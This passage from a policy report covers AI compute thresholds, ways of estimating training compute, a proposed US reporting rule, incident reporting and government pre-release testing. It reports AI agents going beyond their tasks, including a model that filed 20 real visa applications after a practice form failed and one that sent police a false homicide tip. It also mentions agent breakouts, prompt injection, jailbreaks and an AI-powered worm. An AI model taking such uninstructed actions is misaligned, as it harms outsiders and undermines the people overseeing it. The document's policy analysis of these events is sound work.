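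The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4. V3 outperformed GPT-4, but DeepSeek's published figures imply that pretraining it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of nearly seven over 21 months, so V3 was roughly on trend.

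DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that generates long intermediate steps before it answers. R1 scored about 80 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a month later without this kind of training, scored about 37 percent, though it had probably used at least 30 times as much training compute. GPT-4.5 had much broader factual knowledge, but R1's lead in mathematics was a result that Heim and Koessler had thought unlikely.

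Reasoning models also get better results by doing more computation each time someone uses them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could use this to make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. This works only up to a point, because a weak model soon stops benefiting from the extra computation. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be awkward, since whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it.

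The leading developers soon changed how they trained their own models. GPT-4.5 was then OpenAI's largest model, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that many people found it disappointing. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly more capable, yet outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used less compute to train it, apparently by putting more reinforcement learning into a smaller model. If those estimates are right, OpenAI's own models contradict the argument that the best models are the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute for either model, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 crossed 10²⁶ operations.

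These changes also removed the basis for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute. When they wrote, later training usually accounted for about 1 percent of a model's total training compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. California's law counts compute from both pretraining and later training.

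Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student can become nearly as capable with far less compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student might stay below 10²⁵, although the EU could still classify it based on benchmarks. The version of New York's act that legislators passed in 2025 covered students of frontier models if the students cost more than $5 million to train. Distillation is less of a threat to a first filter than it might seem, because someone has to build the teacher first, and it would normally be above the threshold. The regulator would have had a chance to examine the teacher's abilities, though the student may lack the teacher's safeguards.

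Modified models are harder to cover. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for cyberattacks adds almost nothing to the total compute, so a regulator who looks only for large training runs may never notice.

On this evidence, compute thresholds have become worse at ruling models out. A regulator can still infer from a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that a serious developer is spending tens of millions of dollars on a model worth examining. But the regulator can no longer be fairly confident, as in 2024, that a model far below the threshold is behind the frontier.

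### How many models the lines catch

Compute thresholds may miss dangerous models, and a growing number of ordinary models exceed them. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When developers don't disclose enough information, Epoch AI estimates compute partly from benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for counting models, but they can't be used as evidence that compute predicts performance.

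Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the number of frontier AI models will grow. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of training compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges for two of the years.

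| Models caught | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 (51–119) | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 (12–38) | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, running total | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 (6–29) | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

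Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90 percent ranges, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, so the match is only limited support for their forecast. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's data. If more developers follow OpenAI's approach with GPT-5, the count could fall well short of both forecasts.

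The number of models a regulator would oversee could also differ from these totals. For example, the EU doesn't regulate a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have their own duties.

### Moving the line

Efficiency gains and the growing number of models above the threshold require opposite changes to it. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold, to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the three-year example. That would greatly increase the workload. By the end of 2023, 19 models in Kumar and Manning's data had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with four above 10²⁵. To keep the workload steady, the regulator would have to raise the threshold and exempt models as capable as those it once examined.

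Heim and Koessler think any change to the threshold should depend on what people have learned since it was set. Regulators can raise it if testing shows that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or if society has become better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler also read the AI Act as favoring a higher threshold. The act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. They take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, so the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to rise as the frontier advances.

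Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which, every three months, the regulator covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year, and would base it on an index of several measures rather than compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led a research lab, also recommends dynamic thresholds.

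A moving threshold would solve the workload problem, but it would cover only the largest models at any given time. If one company trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, other companies' models below 10²⁷ FLOP would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. Developers also keep their training figures confidential, so the regulator would have to collect them and publish a new threshold each quarter for anyone to know what it was. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold.

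How quickly a threshold can be changed depends on where it is set. The European Commission can amend its 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and in its 2024 proposal the department kept 10²⁶ but raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Changing numbers in a final rule normally requires another round of public comment, unless the rule includes a method for adjusting them. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The NSA's director can change the threshold for covered frontier models at any time, and a developer might find out only when it next asks about a model.

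## Counting the compute used in training

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer can work out which side of it a model falls on. Developers can calculate training compute in two ways, either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024, is a good example for both methods because Meta published the inputs.

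### Counting from the model

The first method needs the number of parameters, P (essentially the model's weights), and the number of tokens, D (the small pieces of text it trains on). If the developer goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice. The formula is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back through the model and calculates how the error depends on each weight and on the numbers entering each layer. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four and the total is six.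 Adjusting the weights adds almost nothing, because it happens once per batch and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of the 10²⁶ in the American rules.

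The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* includes a fuller count for this model, which is about 9 percent above the simple formula for texts of 8,192 tokens. By the same method, attention alone would take more arithmetic than everything in the formula for texts of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta trained on.

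Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the compute is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

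### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model on Nvidia's H100 chip. (The card's total of 39.3 million also covers two smaller models.) That would be 78 days of work on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once. The hours equal 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format Meta used, and the Llama team measured 41 percent utilization in its main setup with 16,384 chips. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak speed and the utilization gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 percent more than the first method gave.

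Correcting for idle time and for attention could close most of this gap. Training stops when hardware fails, and the Llama team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and put useful training at just over 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the published GPU-hours include the idle time, the hardware result drops to about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's allowance for attention raises the first method's result to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ as well. The close match is partly luck. Meta doesn't say whether its GPU-hours include idle time, and it also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer texts. If those came on top of the 15.6 trillion, they would add between 5 and 12 percent to the first method's result.

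Utilization is usually the hardest of the four numbers to guess. It was about 54 percent in Nvidia's tests of the same model on clusters of 576 to 2,304 chips. Anyone who assumed that figure for Meta's much larger cluster would have overestimated the compute by about a third.

The methods' results can differ much more for small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* uses the first method and gets 5.4 × 10²², a twelfth as much. Some of the chip time may have gone into running larger models, since Meta trained this one partly on their outputs, or utilization may have been far below 50 percent.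 The difference matters because the Commission generally treats a language model as "general-purpose" above 10²³ FLOP, and only the Commission's estimate exceeds that threshold.

### Clusters and numerical precision

The cluster test in Executive Order 14110 used only peak speed, so it required no estimate of utilization. Its threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals about 101,000 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s each. A cluster that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 percent utilization. The cluster Meta used for Llama had about 24,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the threshold, but at 41 percent utilization it could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under four months.

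These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips can also store each number in 8 bits, which is less precise but doubles an H100's peak speed to 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, about 50,500 H100s would meet the cluster test. A cluster of 60,000 would be well below the threshold at 16 bits and nearly 20 percent above it at 8 bits. The order covered "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips make this ambiguity worse because they have a 4-bit format about four times as fast as 16-bit.

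Chip makers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which are typically double the ordinary "dense" speeds but apply only when half of the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Large training runs rarely meet this condition. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department told companies to leave sparsity out of their calculations.

Precision affects how long a training run takes but not how many operations it uses. In Nvidia's tests, 576 H100s would have needed 98 days to train the 405B model on a trillion tokens at 16 bits, and 62 days at 8 bits. The first method gives the same total for both. The second has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision of the run, because using the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run would halve the result.

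A regulator could count an 8-bit operation for less than a 16-bit one. American export controls on chips do something similar by multiplying speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 nearly the same score in either format. The Commission instead counts every operation equally, which is simpler but means developers can reach the threshold with less chip time as they move to lower precision.

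### Deciding what belongs in the total

Both formulas work for a single training run. But a finished model usually comes from many runs, some of which failed, and developers may also have trained it on text generated by other models. The Biden order gave no rules for adding up the compute used for these runs and for generating the text. The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. They aren't binding on companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

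The general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines cover most cases explicitly but don't mention failed runs or reinforcement learning, so the answers for those two cases are inferences from the other rules.

| Computation | Does it count toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by inference |
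| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| A failed run whose weights the developer abandons | No, by inference |
| Earlier weights that the developer builds on or merges | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
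| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |

**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons people learn from it, which seems to cover a failed run that produces nothing else. If the developer resumes from a saved copy of the weights, the compute used up to that copy counts because it contributed to the final model. It is less clear whether compute lost between the last saved copy and a crash counts. The first method leaves it out automatically, whereas GPU-hours include it unless the developer subtracts it.

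Generating synthetic text takes only a forward pass, so it uses about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with about 6 for training. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) puts the compute for running 1.56 billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model at 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which matches that rule.

The amounts get large when a developer generates far more text than it keeps. Meta's Llama team typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and selected the best one. Suppose a developer has a 405-billion-parameter model write 3 trillion tokens and trains a new model on the best 100 billion. Generating all the text takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which the 100 billion tokens it keeps account for only 8 × 10²². If the new model's other training took 8 × 10²⁴, counting the discarded text would bring the total above 10²⁵. The Commission counts discarded samples but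 excludes failed experiments in generating data. A developer close to the threshold would therefore have a reason to describe a disappointing batch as a failed experiment.

The same rule partly covers distillation. A developer that trains a small model on private text generated by a large one has to count the compute used to generate that text, but not the much greater compute used to train the large model.

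Any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights counts, which clearly includes the learning step of reinforcement learning. Generating the model's attempts at tasks should count too, because they are a kind of private synthetic data. On that reading, reinforcement learning uses 2 operations per parameter for each token the model generates, plus 6 for each token it learns from. Including this compute can determine whether a model is covered. If a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and the same amount on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. xAI indicated that it split compute equally between the two for Grok 4. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't settle whether running one counts.

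**Fine-tuning another company's model.** The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission says that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

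If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. As a result, a company modifying a model whose compute is undisclosed may face a lower limit than one modifying Llama, even if the two originals used the same compute. A company that exceeds the limit takes on the duties for systemic-risk models if the original was one.

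When the original developer continues the training, however, the Commission regards everything after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model, even after release. The developer therefore keeps adding compute to one total, and a model can cross the threshold months after customers start using it.

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, and the compute used to train all of them then counts toward the merged model's total. Merging two separately trained models that each used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The models are often variants of a single original, as when Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned in different ways. Counting the shared pretraining only once would make sense, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

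### The margin of error

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgment, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. They report the estimate to two significant figures, describe how they arrived at it and document their assumptions. Both results for Llama 3.1 405B would probably meet this standard, since they differ by 19 percent. A margin this wide seems reasonable because developers have to make the first estimate before the main run starts.

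The margin of error makes it harder to tell whether a developer has crossed the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could really be using as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission partly deals with this by requiring developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute and to notify it if they are going to cross. The rules on what to include probably matter more than the margin. In the synthetic data example above, leaving out the discarded text would lower the total by more than a fifth, and leaving out reinforcement learning could halve it.

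### Estimating a closed model from outside

Researchers outside the company use the same two formulas but have to guess the inputs. They might infer the number of active parameters from how fast a model produces text and what the company charges for it. For the hardware method, they can look at chip purchases, a data center's electricity supply and the time between releases. Epoch AI uses published figures where it can and otherwise estimates compute from a model's architecture and data or from its hardware and training time.

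Estimates of training compute have large errors. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" if within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, a range that contains both the European and the American thresholds. Even a confident estimate of the same size would only just establish that the model was above 10²⁵.

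If an outsider knows that a company has 100,000 H100s but not how it used them, estimates of the training compute can vary widely. The training run could plausibly have lasted 60 or 120 days, on half of the chips or all of them, at 30 or 50 percent utilization, with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The lowest combination gives 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest gives 10²⁷, about 13 times as much.

Most closed models released in 2026 have no good public estimate of their training compute. The leading developers generally don't disclose the number of parameters, tokens or chips, or the training time. Mixture-of-experts designs make the number of active parameters hard to infer, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into reinforcement learning or into generating synthetic data that was later discarded. A new release may also be an older model trained further, so the time between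 releases is a poor guide to the compute used. Estimates based on benchmark scores have also become less reliable, for the same reasons that compute thresholds have.

Outside estimates are useful for roughly counting models and for spotting developers whose claims look implausible, but they are far too imprecise to prove that a particular company crossed a legal threshold. A cloud provider that can observe the chips during the run can narrow the estimate, but only the developer has all the records needed to calculate the total.

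## Requiring developers to report

The most detailed American plan for requiring developers to report their own figures is a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS never finalized the rule, but its text shows the decisions that anyone drafting a reporting requirement has to make, and a few mistakes to avoid.

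### What BIS proposed

The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. It would have covered universities as well as companies. A French company training a model in France would not have had to report to BIS, even if it sold the model to Americans.

A company had to report to BIS if it carried out a training run above the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster above the order's speed threshold. The law blog Inside Government Contracts pointed out that a company also had to notify BIS if it planned to do either within six months. The department left biology models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

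BIS dropped the words "single datacenter" used in Biden's order, so a developer might have had to count several sites together if a fast enough network joined them. BIS was less careful about what counted as a single training run. Its definition of training included both pretraining and fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to a single "training run". If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and the same number for reinforcement learning, it was unclear whether that was one run above the threshold or two below it.

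Developers would have to email notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, covering their plans for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The table shows the timeline for a developer that plans to start a large training run on September 1. The proposal set no deadlines for BIS, so the dates on which it acts are assumptions.

| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example |
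|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies BIS of the planned run | Next quarterly date | April 15 |
| BIS sends its questions | No limit | May 1 |
| Developer answers | 30 calendar days | May 31 |
| Developer corrects an incomplete answer | 14 calendar days from BIS's notice of June 10 | June 24 |
| Developer answers clarifying questions | 7 calendar days from BIS's request of July 1, unless BIS extends it | July 8 |

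In this case, BIS has its answers almost two months before training starts. It can get them much later when a company decides to train on short notice. A company with 100,000 H100-class chips could decide on April 16 to start a run, pass 10²⁶ operations by the middle of May and not have to notify BIS until July 15. BIS might then get its answers in mid-August. This would be rare, since developers usually plan their largest runs well ahead.

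A developer with no new runs or clusters had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The preamble (Federal Register, 2024) describes these filings as confirming that the developer has no "additions, updates, or changes" to its earlier information. But the regulation itself requires confirmation only that there are no new runs or clusters, and testing a finished model does not count as either. A developer that trained a model in spring and discovered in autumn that the model could help design a pathogen might therefore have had nothing to report.

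### Reporting test results without having to pass

BIS's questions had to cover the developer's training activities, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the developer protected the training and the weights against theft or tampering. They also had to cover the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and any fixes the developer had made. BIS could add other questions about safety, reliability or national security. In the preamble, BIS said it most wanted test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

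The proposal required developers to report these results, but it set no minimum score, made no particular tests compulsory and gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no power to delay a release. A developer could have told BIS that its model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon and released the model the next day without breaking the rule. Although the proposal set no standards for safety or reliability, BIS's announcement called the reports vital for ensuring that models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

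This arrangement gives careless developers an advantage, because a company that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to report. BIS could have compared a blank answer with competitors' filings and asked for an explanation, but it could not have ordered the missing test. Inside Government Contracts expected that the government might use the answers to pick models secure enough for military use, which would give developers hoping for defense contracts another reason to present their results favorably.

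BIS expected reporting to take little work. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on their reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. For five, it is 1,000 hours each. BIS didn't explain how it reached the total, but even several times as many hours would be a small expense compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

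### The survey of January 2024

Before it proposed the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey went out on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order. Akin's law firm summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey covered models trained with a large amount of compute and the safety testing done on them.

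Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reported that the department wouldn't say which companies had to respond. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that by September the department had collected initial answers from major AI developers and compute providers. Section 705 of the DPA forbids the government to disclose such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense, so outsiders know little about what BIS learned.

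Although BIS had the survey answers, its proposal gave only a range of zero to 15 companies and cited Epoch AI's public research to show that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Perhaps BIS had learned little more than that from the survey. It may also have been protecting the respondents, because an exact count could have revealed whether anyone was already planning a training run above 10²⁶.

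The survey also shows that an administration can act quickly when it needs only a questionnaire. BIS already had regulations for industrial surveys, so it sent one within three months of Biden's order, but the rule for regular reporting was still unfinished a year later.

### Where the proposal stands

BIS took public comments until October 11, 2024, but never issued a final rule. No developer had to file a quarterly notice, so formally withdrawing the proposal would not change anyone's duties.

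Part of the legal basis remains. BIS cited three authorities: the DPA, a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under it, and Biden's order. Trump revoked only the last, in January 2025. As long as the DPA remains in force, BIS could propose a similar rule without a new statute, though it would have to rewrite the parts that depend on the revoked order and would be wise to ask for new public comments. For now, no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

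### Choices for a future rule

When the survey went out, industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, Axios reported. BIS had no power to delay a model, so the more serious risks of reporting are that secrets could be exposed and that BIS could collect the wrong information. BIS invited comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the data, and where to set the thresholds.

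**Before or after training.** If BIS asks about security before a training run, the developer can improve it before there are weights to steal. But plans change, and the developer can't yet say what the model will be able to do. It may also be unclear when an idea has become a plan, and BIS didn't define "plans." It did define "knowledge," by reference to the export regulations, but never used the word in the reporting duty.

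A report made after training can include test results. But if the rule ties that report to public release, it may come too late, because a model can do damage before it is released, as in the Hugging Face breach. A good rule would probably require a brief notice before training and a second report before the model gets wide access to the developer's own systems. BIS's proposal provided for the notice but did not reliably provide for the second report.

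Fixed questions tell companies what records to keep and let officials compare the answers, but they go out of date. A form written in early 2024 would probably have asked a lot about pretraining and little about reinforcement learning, which some developers were using on a similar scale by 2025. BIS fixed four topics and left the exact questions open, which seems sensible for a group of at most 15 companies. This approach requires officials who know enough to ask good questions, and a developer might have to produce unfamiliar records within 30 days.

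The reports would have given one agency the locations of the largest clusters and descriptions of how each company protects its model weights. A foreign intelligence service would find that collection extremely useful. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", yet it wanted companies to send their first notices by email. Hackers linked to China had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account in 2023.

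The government could instead leave the most sensitive documents with the developer and read them there, since section 705 allows inspections. To detect later tampering, officials could keep a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They could not search across companies, which matters if several developers have the same security flaw. On-site inspection still seems better for details of how a company guards its weights. A central database is easier to justify for basic facts such as the size and date of a run.

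### Reports about incidents

Quarterly reports suit developers' plans but are too slow for accidents. Under BIS's calendar, if an agent broke into another company on April 16, the government might not learn of it until summer, and then only if it asked the right question. This became a practical problem in 2026. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

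A rule requiring developers to report incidents first has to define an incident. On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their central term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. Examples include unauthorized payments and messages to outsiders. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

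The agencies exclude actions caused mainly by an attacker, for instance through prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). This distinction helps researchers separate a model that was tricked from one that exceeded its task unprompted. But it is a poor test for whether to report urgently, because a company may need weeks to find out which happened.

Thresholds can also exclude serious events. California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organization. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) notes that GovAI recommends covering near-misses too, and agrees because they can reveal which safeguards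 repeatedly come close to failing. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so it would make sense to require reports of serious incidents within days and a periodic summary of near-misses.

A short reporting deadline does not reduce the time a developer takes to discover an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports. If the law had required notice within a day of discovery, the police would have learned of the tip perhaps a week or two sooner. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and only better monitoring of its own agents would have shortened that.

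Candid reports are harder to secure, because a useful report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. To encourage candor in aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects pilots' confidential reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Such leniency suits AI developers less well, because they are large companies whose mistakes can harm strangers, and an amnesty could leave those people without a remedy. A narrower protection would bar agencies from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the violation in other ways.

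Reporting by frontier developers would also miss some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn what people do with it. Reports of such incidents would have to come from victims, security researchers and companies that deploy agents.

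### The call of October 2026

The federal government demanded incident reports before it had a system for receiving them. During testing, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed these and other incidents to the government in early October.

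On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, responded with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place against a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

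The statement cited no law. It referred to national security and to the administration's "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers. That memorandum is apparently the Accord, which, as Delo points out, contains no duty to notify regulators. The Force is not a regulatory agency either. The statement didn't define an incident, say where to send a report or name a penalty for not reporting, so "mandate" in the Axios headline is too strong. Companies still had reasons to comply, since the Force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, said a week later that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

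At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Force agreed to "develop protocols and mechanisms" for early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, was assigned to design the system. His remit includes jailbreaks, which makes it broader than the agencies' definition of a control incident. On October 17, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

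By November the administration was offering incentives as well as warnings. At a meeting on November 12, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA's account of the meeting describes relief for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, so it is uncertain how much protection AI developers would get. Michael also reported progress on national reporting standards, which he was still working on.

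As of early December 2026, a developer can report an incident directly to the Force or through the voluntary channels described in guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. The administration has announced no compulsory system, and incident reporting was not among the dated milestones that CNA listed after the December 3 meeting on the Accord. To get compulsory reports sooner than a new rule would allow, the Force could ask BIS to send developers another mandatory survey, this one about incidents, provided that Congress does not let the DPA lapse.

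## Government testing before a model is released

A developer's report covers only the tests the developer chose to run. With pre-release access, government evaluators can test a model before the developer makes it available to others, and they can choose the tests themselves. American developers grant this access voluntarily, so each company agrees on the terms with the government.

### How a test works

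The government and the developer first agree in writing on what evaluators may look for, who may see the results and how the government will protect the developer's secrets. The developer then supplies a version of the model, usually a nearly finished one. It can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators send requests to it, or install a copy on government machines, where evaluators can more easily ask classified questions.

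The model that developers give government evaluators often differs from the one customers will get. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block some of what gets through. An evaluator who receives only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. The latest agreements signed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, therefore let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Evaluators can also try to bypass the safeguards on the ordinary version to see how well they work.

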